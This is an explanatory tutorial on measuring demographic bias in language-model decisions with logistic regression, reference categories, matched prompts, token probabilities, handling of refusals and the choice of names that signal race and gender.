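# Measuring how demographic attributes shift language-model outputs with logistic regression and a reference category

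## What a regression audit does

A regression audit tests whether, and by how much, a language model's treatment of a person changes when only the person's apparent group changes. The auditor writes a prompt, the model's input text, about a person whose case calls for a decision, such as whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or prescribe a strong painkiller. The auditor then changes only the words that signal the person's race, gender, age or other attribute, and records each answer. Those words are the *cue*, which may be a stated label, a name or a dialect. A regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to one or more features, then estimates how much each group's outcomes differ from those of a chosen comparison group.

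### Correspondence experiments

The method comes from research on discrimination by human employers. Survey data on wages and jobs cannot settle whether employers treat Black and White workers differently, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. One alternative is to send matched pairs of actors to real interviews, but no training makes two people identical, the actors know what the study is for, and each pair is expensive. In a correspondence experiment, researchers instead send employers fictitious written applications and vary only a signal of group membership, usually the name.

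British researchers were testing employers this way by about 1970, but the best-known example is American. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They usually sent four résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, choosing the names from birth records. They then counted the employers who phoned or emailed to offer an interview.

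The researchers sent 4,870 résumés, half with White names and half with Black names. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, or about one for every 10 sent. Those with Black names received callbacks 6.45% of the time, or about one for every 15, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in schooling or experience could not account for the gap.

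That average gap came entirely from roughly one advertisement in eight. Nobody received a callback at 83% of the advertisements, while about 8.4% of employers favoured the White names and 3.5% favoured the Black ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledge that callbacks are a crude outcome, since they don't show whether an applicant got the job or what it paid.

Later experiments had similar results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and changed little over time. The largest experiment it cites, with more than 83,000 applications, found a penalty of 2.1 percentage points for distinctively Black names.

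### From callback rates to a coefficient

The callback data are a simple example of logistic regression with a yes-or-no outcome. *Logistic Regression*, a set of university teaching slides by Dogucu, works through them from the raw counts.

| Names on the résumés | Callbacks | No callback | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 235 | 2,200 | 0.0965 | 0.1068 | −2.237 |
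| Black | 157 | 2,278 | 0.0645 | 0.0689 | −2.675 |

The *probability* p is the share of résumés that drew a callback. The *odds* are p/(1 − p), the chance of a callback divided by the chance of none. For White names the odds are 235/2,200, or 0.1068, which is about one callback for every nine rejections. The *log-odds*, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when a callback is as likely as not and negative when it is less likely, as it is here for both groups.

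The reason for the transformation, as UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* explains, is that a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes it awkward to model as a sum of separate influences. Log-odds can take any value. Logistic regression therefore puts the sum on that scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature of the case, each b is a coefficient that the software estimates from the data, and b₀ is the intercept. Group membership enters as a *dummy variable*, a column of zeros and ones. Here a single column is enough, with a 1 for every résumé that carries a Black name and a 0 for every other:

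log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × Black

White names have no column of their own. They are the *reference category*, the group against which the coefficient compares the other; how auditors choose it is a matter for the section on coding. For a White name the dummy is 0 and the second term vanishes, so the intercept is simply the White log-odds, −2.237. For a Black name the dummy is 1, and the two terms must add up to −2.675. The coefficient is the difference:

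b₁ = −2.675 − (−2.237) = −0.438

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so exponentiating the coefficient gives the *odds ratio*, e^(−0.438) = 0.0689/0.1068 = 0.645. The odds of a callback for a Black name were about 65% of the odds for a White name. The ratio of the two callback rates is close to this, at 0.67, but the two ratios differ more when the outcome is common.

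Log-odds can be converted back to a probability. If L is the log-odds, then p = e^L / (1 + e^L). For Black names, e^(−2.675) is 0.0689, and 0.0689/1.0689 gives the original probability of 0.0645.

Dogucu's own output looks different because the software orders groups alphabetically, which makes Black the reference category. The intercept becomes −2.675, the coefficient for White names +0.438 and the odds ratio 1.55. Both versions describe the same employer behavior. A reader can't interpret a minus sign in a published table without knowing which group is the reference, which has no row of its own.

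### When a language model makes the decision

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same experiment on fourteen language models, giving each model the same résumé in two separate requests and changing only the name. The two prompts form a *matched pair*, which is *discordant* if the answers differ. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé twice under two names, so they sent different résumés and relied on randomisation to even out the differences.

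Each model in the study judged 24,024 such pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should go on to a telephone screening. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, said yes to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443. All other pairs were ties, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. That resembles the human result. But every model released in 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names, so an audit of an old model is poor evidence about its successors.

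A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer may change even when the prompt does not. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an earlier test in which a clinical system took different actions in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. If changing a name flips 9% of such a system's answers, the name may have had no effect. In their own audit, they presented each medical case under eight identities with the same sampling seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and compared the answers for each identity with those for a White man. They separately measured how often the answer changed when the patient stayed the same.

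An audit of a language model can also easily collect many responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed most of a year to send fewer than 5,000 résumés. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and completed each in twelve versions (two genders by six racial or ethnic groups). They then had five models judge every version five times in each of two recruiter roles, for a total of 1,490,400 requests. Samples this large can make very small differences statistically detectable, but a million answers to prompts built from six *templates*, texts that stay fixed while the cue inside them changes, still describe only six situations.

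An auditor can sometimes use the model's probabilities as well as its answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*), and some providers disclose these figures. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used them to audit Claude 2.0, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They wrote 70 decision questions and filled each with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races. For each of the 9,450 resulting prompts, they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This method can detect shifts too small to change the answer. If a change of cue lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.7, the most likely answer is still yes and a record of answers may not show the change, but the log-odds drop from 2.20 to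 0.85. Because the outcome was already a number on the log-odds scale, the team fitted a linear regression, whose coefficients have the same units as those of a logistic regression.

Access to token probabilities has been shrinking. In the post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the same of all OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These are users' reports rather than company statements, but an auditor of a current model will probably have to work from its answers alone.

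### Assigned cues and observed people

In the audits described so far, the auditor decides which group a person appears to belong to. Other audits take real people whose race or gender is on record, run their files through the system, and compare the results by group. The two designs measure different things, even though their regression tables can look much the same.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran both kinds of audit on applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants from 1 to 5 and calculated *selection ratios*, one group's rate of passing a threshold divided by another's. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to report a similar ratio. With the threshold at 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants.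 At 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups were nearly level. The estimates were imprecise, but the bigger problem was that a model that ignored race altogether would still produce unequal rates if one group in the pool really was better qualified.

The researchers assigned the demographic cues themselves by making eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and other indications of identity, so every group had the same qualifications. Across eight models of that period, the women's versions scored moderately higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the White ones.

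The assigned design provides this clarity, but it measures only the effects of the details the auditor varies. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. It would pass a name-swapping audit, yet race could still influence its scores through other details in the file. A comparison of real applicants would pick up that influence, mixed with any true difference in qualifications. Most of what follows concerns assigned cues, and a later section covers audits in which nobody assigned the demographics.

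### Why a regression and not a table of averages

In the worked example, the regression added nothing to the estimate, because division and a logarithm gave every number. The same is true of some much larger audits. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied five two-valued attributes (gender, race, age, citizenship and education) in all 32 combinations and collected 17,280 ratings from 18 models. Chupilkin notes that in a balanced design like this, the coefficients of a linear regression equal the plain differences between group averages. Tamkin and colleagues checked their regression against simple differences in average log-odds and got very similar estimates.

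Regression is useful partly because it handles several attributes together. In Chupilkin's hiring scenario, which rates applicants on a 100-point scale, one equation estimates differences of +0.37 points for women against men, +1.14 for Black against White applicants and +2.13 for applicants with a degree against those without. Every rating contributes to all three estimates. The equation can also predict the outcome for a person with a particular set of attributes. *Logistic regression*, a textbook chapter on the 2004 résumé data, adds up the coefficients for a man applying in Chicago with 14 years' experience, an e-mail address, no honours and no military service. His predicted chance of a callback is 8.4% with a White name and 5.5% with a Black one.

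Adjustment matters more, mainly when the balance fails. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, rated applications on a five-point scale and re-ran some with reworded instructions. The new wording seemed to shift the comparison against Black names by 0.32 points. But in that subset, the Black names were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. Once the regression compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was −0.01. The auditors had chosen every name themselves, but the way they assigned names to applications still produced an apparent bias.

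Adjusting for other variables is a useful check on randomisation, because if randomisation has worked, the estimated effect should change little. In Dogucu's slides, adding years of experience and city to the 2004 callback model moves the race coefficient from 0.438 to 0.440. In the textbook chapter, the coefficient is 0.442 with seven other features in the model.

The regression also reports a standard error for each coefficient, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary if the experiment were repeated. In the callback data, the race coefficient has a standard error of 0.107 and lies about four standard errors from zero. This calculation treats all 4,870 résumés as independent, but up to four went to the same employer, so Bertrand and Mullainathan corrected the standard errors in their regressions for this grouping. Standard errors for a language model's answers need a similar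 correction, since thousands of answers may share one template or one name.

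## Designing the prompts and recording the answers

### Choosing decisions and writing templates

The coefficients in a regression audit can be interpreted only if "yes" means the same thing in every prompt. The usual rule is that "yes" must clearly benefit the person described. Suppose some prompts ask whether to grant a licence and others ask whether to revoke one. A model that favours a group will answer "yes" more often for that group when the prompt is about granting and less often when it is about revoking, and these differences may cancel out in the average.

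Tamkin and colleagues applied this rule by hand to 96 templates that a language model had drafted, and kept 70. They rejected questions with no clear beneficiary, such as whether a government should issue a weather warning, and texts about children or students, which would have produced phrases like "a 90-year-old child". Their instructions called for cases that favoured "yes" but included some reasons against it. A model will probably approve an outstanding applicant whatever the cue, so an audit full of such applicants will show no gap. Borderline cases make a gap easier to detect, but results from them will overstate how often a cue would change the outcome in a pool where most cases are clear.

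Nothing outside the placeholder should hint at the attribute. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model insert the age, race and gender and smooth the grammar, which can change other wording too. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) reprints one of the resulting texts, which describes a 20-year-old who needs a kidney and ends by asking about "this young patient". If the version for an 80-year-old lacks the word "young", the age coefficient includes the effect of that word. An auditor can check for such differences by putting the placeholder back into every finished prompt and confirming that all versions of a template are identical except for pronouns and articles.

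Researchers also have to choose how to word the cue. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of telling a model whom to imitate: a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") and a labelled field ("a person of gender 'female'"). Names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions than explicit labels did. The tasks involved role-playing rather than decisions, but the finding is a good reason to use the same form of cue for every group. Lutz and colleagues also wrote two phrasings of each template, so that an effect of the phrasing would not be mistaken for an effect of the cue.

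### Crossing every cue with every template

In *full crossing*, every level of each attribute appears with every level of the others. Facchini (2026) used this design in *Auditing a Moving Target*, where language models acted as venture capitalists and decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed fixed while the founder varied by gender (two), origin (six groups), name (three for each combination of gender and origin), university prestige (two levels) and university country (three). This gave 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, which took 5,400 requests per model.

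Half of the women in this design attended an elite university, and so did half of the men, so an effect of education cannot show up in the gender coefficient. Full crossing also lets the auditor test whether one attribute changes the effect of another, for example whether prestige helps men more than women. Names cannot be fully crossed, because each belongs to one gender and one origin. Facchini could compare the same name at two universities but had to use different names to compare women with men.

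Every template should also appear with every cue, so that an easy case raises all groups' rates together. If one group's names are paired with the harder cases, that group will look disfavoured even if names have no effect on the model's answers.

Each new attribute multiplies the number of prompts, so full crossing soon requires a great many. The auditor can instead assign a cue to each prompt at random. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so they can be noticeably uneven in a small sample. A reasonable compromise is to draw templates at random but run every cue in each one, which preserves the matched pairs.

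The order of the requests should be random too. Facchini ran six pitches in the same order for every model, so could not separate the effect of a pitch from a change in the model during the run. Such a change may have occurred in one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the advantage of an elite university grew from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second, although this shift was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

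Before trusting a null result, an auditor can also plant a gap of known size and check whether the audit recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this, and their estimates tracked the planted sizes.

### The no-cue condition

Some audits add prompts with no demographic information. Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Biased Samaritan* with ten models available in late 2024. They wrote 103 everyday situations in which one person could help another, phrased each in four ways, and had the models rate from 1 to 100 how likely the first person was to help. The prompts described that person either as a member of a stated group or only as a "person".

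GPT-4 Turbo rated African Americans 5.87 points below the unlabelled person and White people 7.62 points below, which puts African Americans 1.75 points above White people. Whether the model favoured African Americans therefore depends on whether they are compared with the unlabelled person or with White people.

Comparing two labelled groups measures the effect of changing the race, because both prompts mention one. Comparing a labelled group with the no-cue prompt mixes the effect of the particular race with the effect of mentioning race at all. The comparison between groups is the relevant one for equal treatment, while the no-cue comparison is more useful for deciding whether to strip demographic details from an application's input.

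White, male and middle-aged people were the least likely to receive ratings that differed from the no-cue rating. Fagan and colleagues infer that the models default to such a person when the prompt gives no demographic cue. That would explain the pattern, but so would another possibility: mentioning race raised ratings, and the word "White" happened to lower them by the same amount.

### What to record, and which regression fits it

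The same prompt can yield several kinds of outcome, and each calls for its own regression.

| Recorded outcome | Suitable regression | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled yes or no | Logistic | Very noisy for any single prompt |
| Repeated samples of one prompt | Logistic, on the number of yes answers | More requests, but no new cases |
| Normalised probability of "yes" | Linear, on the logit | Many providers no longer disclose it |
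| Top answer | Logistic | Misses shifts that do not change the answer |
| Rating | Ordinal logistic | Models often use only a few values |
| Refusal | Logistic (refused or not), or multinomial (yes, no, refused) | Depends on how the auditor detects refusals |

Sampled answers vary by chance. If the model's probability of "yes" is 0.9, one request in ten will return "no" on average. The share of "yes" answers across 25 repeats of the prompt estimates that probability with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/25), or 0.06.

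Token probabilities give the figure directly. The normalised probability is

p_norm = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

so that if "yes" has probability 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and all other tokens share the rest, p_norm is 0.75. The division discards whatever the model might have said instead. Suppose that for one group the probabilities are 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", while for another they are 0.45 and 0.05, with the remaining half on the opening words of a refusal. Both groups have a p_norm of 0.90, and the refusals have vanished.

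The auditor should therefore check the sum p(yes) + p(no) for each group. Tamkin and colleagues confirmed that this sum exceeded 0.99 on average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of models prompted with demographic profiles, found that the answer options held at least 96.7% of the probability in every model. On questions about offensive text, where refusals were most likely, adding a profile changed that share by less than 0.0001.

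Probabilities for the first token may also differ from the answer a model then writes. Havinga asked Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, to rate on a seven-point scale how acceptable it was to torture a man, or a woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Torturing the man was 1.50 points more acceptable according to the probabilities, but only 0.59 points more acceptable in the written answers. The two methods agreed on most other measures.

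Ratings have an order but no guaranteed spacing, since the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Ordinal logistic regression uses only the order. For each point j on the scale it models the odds of a rating above j:

log(P(rating > j) / P(rating ≤ j)) = b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ − cⱼ

Each point has its own threshold cⱼ, but the coefficients are the same at every point. If the group's effect is similar along the whole scale, the exponential of a coefficient is the odds ratio for scoring above any point. Many audits use linear regression instead because it is easier to read, but averages can mislead when the language model uses few values. In Facchini's study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one of three amounts for 90 to 95% of its investments. Facchini therefore added a rank-based measure, which is the chance that a random case from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the chance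 of the reverse.

Dividing a gap by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Between two versions of Mistral's large model, the advantage of an elite university fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but the standardised advantage rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the amounts had become less spread out.

Some tasks have two outcomes, such as whether a founder is funded and how much they receive, and a gap can move from one to the other. DeepSeek's V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them €30,435 more. The gap in funding rates was 33 points in its successor, while the gap in amounts was only €9,403. An audit that recorded only the sums given to funded founders would have shown a large improvement. It would also have compared groups that were no longer alike, because the university had influenced who received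 funding.

### Probabilities near 0 and 1

If a model approves 95% of a reference group, another group's approval probability can be at most five percentage points higher, however strongly the model's outputs favor that group. The logit scale has no such limit, but the log-odds of a probability of exactly 1 are infinite, so no regression can use them.

The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces extreme values with a fixed limit. One of Havinga's models reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so a reported 1.00 could mean any probability above 0.995. Havinga therefore set every value above 0.995 to 0.995 and every value below 0.005 to 0.005.

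The clipping limit affects the result. A change from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds. A change from 0.99 to a reported 1.00 adds 0.70 if the limit is 0.995, and 2.31 if it is 0.999. A few prompts with probabilities near 1 can therefore affect the result more than many with probabilities near 0.5. Clipping can also erase a gap, because a limit of 0.995 turns true probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9999 into the same value. It is sensible to choose the limit before seeing the results and then repeat the analysis with a different one.

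### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer or give an answer that the auditor's software cannot read. Many auditors drop these cases, which is safe only if the cases are equally common and of the same kind in every group.

Suppose an audit sends 100 prompts for each of two groups. Group A receives 60 yeses and 40 noes, and group B receives 45 yeses, 30 noes and 25 refusals. If the auditor drops the refusals, both groups have an approval rate of 60%, although B received 15 fewer approvals. If B had instead received 60 yeses, 15 noes and 25 refusals, dropping the refusals would raise its approval rate to 80% and make it appear to have an advantage, although both groups received the same number of approvals.

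A model may refuse prompts about one group much more often than prompts about another. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) sent three small open models prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. Two of the models never refused, but Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76. The researchers' original filter would have given a ratio of 1.15, because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that used a curly one.

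Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group, next to the results for completed answers. Some answers fall between refusal and completion and need their own category. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts responses to harmful requests into compliance, partial refusal and refusal, and reports higher refusal rates for historically marginalised groups such as transgender people. The auditor has to decide what a refusal means in the task, because refusing a harmful request about a group may protect that group, while refusing to assess a loan application withholds a service. If the application would treat a refusal as a rejection, the simplest outcome is a binary variable that separates "yes" from every other answer.

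*Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which examines models that classify people by name, predicts that refusals will be more common for ambiguous names and for some groups, partly because the model is uncertain about them. If the same happens when prompts use names as demographic cues, dropping refusals would also change which names represent each group.

Formatting failures can follow the same pattern. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) warn that researchers often discard unreadable responses or count them as refusals, which can distort comparisons between models. In part of Facchini's study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave badly formatted answers for 0.73% of founders with minority names and 0.27% of those with majority names. Facchini recovered all of these answers with a fixed rule. Leaving them out would have changed the estimated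 effect of an elite university by at most 0.007 standard deviations.

An auditor who cannot recover the missing answers can calculate the gap between the groups twice, first counting every missing answer in favour of one group, then in favour of the other. For a yes-or-no outcome with missing rates of 0.73% and 0.27%, the two results are one percentage point apart. With Llama's refusal rates, they would be more than 100 points apart, so the auditor could not tell from the completed answers alone which group the model favoured.

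### Six decision models

Havinga's October 2026 audit shows how much the choice of outcome matters in current systems. It covers *decision models*, which are language models trained to choose among listed options. These models return a probability for each option without writing any text, and an application then acts on the top answer, the option with the highest probability. Havinga tested Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, and five open models from Perplexity, Cloudflare, IBM, Liquid AI and the developer Jared Palmer. Havinga found no measurements of bias in the models' documentation.

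Each model received the 9,450 prompts that Tamkin and colleagues had published, which cross 70 decisions with nine ages, five races and three genders. Every request included the same question about whether the answer to the question at the end of the text was yes. For each combination of decision, age and race, Havinga subtracted the log-odds of "yes" for the man from the log-odds for the woman. This gave 3,150 differences, or 45 for each decision. The significance tests used the 70 decision averages as the data because the 45 versions of one decision are not independent.

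The table gives the estimated effects in log-odds. The gender columns show effects relative to men, and the last column shows the lowest and highest of four race effects, each relative to White people.

| Model | Women | Non-binary people | Each extra decade of age | Race, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (TypeSafe AI) | +0.050 | +0.046 | −0.009 | +0.001 to +0.109 |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | +0.080 | +0.210 | −0.008 | −0.012 to +0.196 |
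| clef-flash (Cloudflare) | +0.097 | +0.145 | −0.022 | +0.057 to +0.158 |
| granite-switch (IBM) | +0.082 | +0.126 | −0.040 | +0.090 to +0.134 |
| Kev (Jared Palmer) | +0.058 | +0.060 | −0.004 | +0.016 to +0.079 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | +0.018 | +0.024 | −0.001 | +0.009 to +0.048 |

Five of the six models favoured women by 0.05 to 0.10, and d1's smaller difference was not statistically significant. These effects are small. An increase of 0.10 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, and no model's average probability of "yes" was more than 1.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. In every model, the largest race effect was larger than the difference between women and men. IBM's model may have larger differences than the table shows, because its average probability of "yes" was 0.90 and clipping reduces differences near the upper limit.

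Replacing the man with a woman changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of the 3,150 pairs, or 1 to 3.5%. Most changes went from no to yes, but Perplexity's model changed in both directions and d1 changed more often to no. Some of Jev's changes were noise. When Havinga resent it all 9,450 requests unaltered, 135 top answers changed. At that rate, the two answers would differ in about 45 of its 3,150 pairs even if gender had no effect. The other five models repeated their answers exactly when they received one request at a time.

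### How a small preference becomes a large one

Recording only the model's top answer converts each probability into a yes or a no. If a model's probability of "yes" is always 0.52 for women and 0.48 for men, the gap is 4 percentage points, but every woman receives a yes and every man a no. If the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.88, the gap would be the same size, but everyone would receive a yes. A small shift in log-odds changes the top answer only when the probability was already close to 0.5, so its effect on decisions depends on how many cases are near that point.

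Few of the 70 decisions did, but other tasks in Havinga's study had more. The models guessed whether a boy or a girl had written a sentence that contained no clue to gender. Cloudflare's model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", yet 89% of its top answers that named one of the two were "girl". When Havinga added "can't tell" to the options, the model chose it every time, so the list of permitted answers mattered as much as how they were read. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied pronoun choices in six older open models and likewise found that discrete choices tended to show more bias than token probabilities.

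Many applications act only on answers above a certain confidence. For a yes-or-no question, TypeSafe's example threshold corresponds to a probability of at least 0.75 for the top answer. Among the pairs in which changing the gender changed the decision, only one had two answers that met that threshold. An application that used this threshold and sent less certain cases to a person would therefore rarely have acted on opposite answers for a man and a woman.

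The same threshold was less helpful on questions designed to invite stereotypes, such as which of two people was the secretary when the text did not say. It removed many answers that named a person, but a smaller share of the stereotyped ones than of the others. Stereotyped answers therefore rose from 76% to 85% of the total for IBM's model, and from 81% to 100% for Perplexity's, which had only 16 answers left.

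An audit should record the output that the application uses. This is the top answer if software approves every case with a probability above 0.5, the probability if software ranks applicants by it, and the text if a person reads a written recommendation. Probabilities are also worth saving whenever they are available, because a preference that changed no decisions in the test set might change some in a pool with more borderline cases.

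Havinga adds that the audit should use the application's own threshold and model version, with several wordings and option orders. The decision task used a single question wording and stated each person's gender explicitly, so its figures may not hold for other wordings or for prompts that only suggest gender through a name. The model version can change even when the application's code does not. Applications that requested "jev-latest" began receiving Jev 1.14 instead of 1.13, and between those versions the share of "non-binary" guesses about the children's sentences fell from 66% to 47%.

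## Choosing names that signal race and gender

Many audits leave race and gender unstated and let the person's name suggest them, as it would on a real application. The auditor needs names that are much more common in one group than in another but otherwise differ as little as possible.

### The name ratio

For the 2004 résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for the most distinctive names. Their measure was the *name ratio*, which for a Black name is

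R = P(name | Black) / P(name | White)

To measure how strongly a name signals that a person is Black, an auditor can divide the share of Black babies who have the name by the share of White babies who have it. For a White name, the division is reversed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's published list, Tyrone has a ratio of 62.5 and Jamal has a ratio of 257. Most of the other names have an infinite ratio because the records contained no baby of the other race with that name. An infinite ratio isn't always a stronger signal, since three Black babies and no White ones would be enough to produce it. The auditor should therefore also require a minimum number of births.

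The economists Fryer and Levitt, in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (2004), put the same information on a scale with fixed limits. With limits of 0 and 1, their index is

P(name | Black) / (P(name | Black) + P(name | White)) = R / (R + 1)

A name ratio of 10 gives an index of 10/11, or 0.91. This does not mean that 91% of people with the name are Black, which would be true only if the two groups were the same size. Bayes' rule takes the sizes into account:

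P(Black | name) / P(White | name) = R × (Black population / White population)

The United States has roughly 13 Black people for every 60 White people. With that proportion, a ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 × 13/60, or 2.17, and a probability of only 0.68. A probability of 0.9 requires odds of 9, and therefore a ratio of 9 × 60/13, or about 42.

White names meet the same cut-off far more easily. The table shows the name ratio that each group needs in this two-group population.

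| Minimum P(group \| name) | Ratio needed for a Black name | Ratio needed for a White name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 41.5 | 1.95 |

A name that is equally common in both groups belongs to a White person with probability 60/73, or 0.82. A rule that requires a probability of at least 0.8 would therefore label such a name "White", even though it carries no information about race. A cut-off on the name ratio or the index avoids this problem because it is equally strict for both groups.

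Surnames work the same way. Libgober and Dasgupta (2019), in *An Email Experiment to Identify the Effect of Racial Discrimination*, calculated probabilities for full names from Florida's voter file. They assumed that first names and surnames are independent within each race, so they could multiply the ratios for the two names. The first name Terence and the surname Austin are each 2.16 times as common among Black voters as among White voters, so the full name is 4.7 times as common. But the file has about 4.7 White voters for every Black voter, so a Terence Austin is about as likely to be White as Black.

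### Sources of name data

Birth records cover nearly everyone born in a given place and period, but names go out of fashion. The babies in the Massachusetts records are now about 50, so their names may not suit a prompt about a recent graduate. The US Social Security Administration publishes national counts of baby names by year and sex. Auditors often use these counts to establish a name's gender and typical age, but the counts don't include race.

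Old lists can still work reasonably well. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) combined names from the Massachusetts list and Fryer and Levitt's California list. She then searched the web for people with those first names and recorded the race their photographs suggested. The names predicted race correctly for 88% of people with Black names and 96% of those with White names.

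The largest source is the voter registration files of six Southern states, where people report their own race. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) compiles 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames from these files and gives both P(race | name) and P(name | race). P(name | race) is the one to use for a name ratio, because P(race | name) depends on the racial make-up of the files. Black people are a larger share of the population in the South than in the whole country, so P(Black | name) will usually be too high for Black names elsewhere.

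*Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) uses mortgage applications to list 4,250 first names, with the share of people with each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Mortgage applicants are probably older and richer than average, so names common among young or poor people may be missing.

Official records do not show how readers perceive a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because many people surveyed on the street in Chicago did not think of them as Black names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. It also provides ratings of 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, which an auditor can use to find names that differ in race but little else.

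### What a strict cut-off costs

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models from 2023 to write emails telling job applicants whether they had been successful. For the applicants, they took first names that occurred more than 1,000 times in the voter data and gave each one the race of the majority of its holders. They assigned gender the same way, using the Social Security data. They then ranked the names by the size of the racial majority and kept the top 50 for each combination of race and gender.

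This produced 300 names for White, Black and Hispanic people, but fewer than 15 Asian names qualified, so the audit had no Asian group. Asian Americans are a small part of the electorate in those states, and many have first names that are also common among White people. An auditor can add a surname, such as Nguyen or Patel, or accept less distinctive first names, which weaken the cue. If a model associates only some of a group's names with that group, the measured gap will understate how differently the model treats the group. Gender can also be hard to signal, because many Chinese given names are used for both men and women, at least when written in the Latin alphabet.

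Strict rules for choosing names also exclude most people. The nine names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used for Black women accounted for 7.1% of births of Black girls, and their names for Black men accounted for 3.1% of births of Black boys. Their White names accounted for 3.8% of births of White girls and 1.7% of births of White boys. More than 90% of each group had other names, so the gap between Emily and Lakisha may be larger than the gap between typical White and Black women.

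Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, started with common names in the voter data and used a language tool to choose the most distinctive ones. Törnberg converted each name into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings close together, then measured how close it was to phrases such as "Arab person" and "East Asian given names". The final list had 20 men's and 20 women's names for each of five groups, including Asians and Arabs.

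This method solves the shortage, but it favours names that a language model already associates strongly with a group, so the results may exaggerate how the model would treat a typical member. Even so, the average effects across 19 models were only a few percentage points. Models judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 points more often than people with White names, and "self-disciplined" 6.0 points less often.

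### Social class

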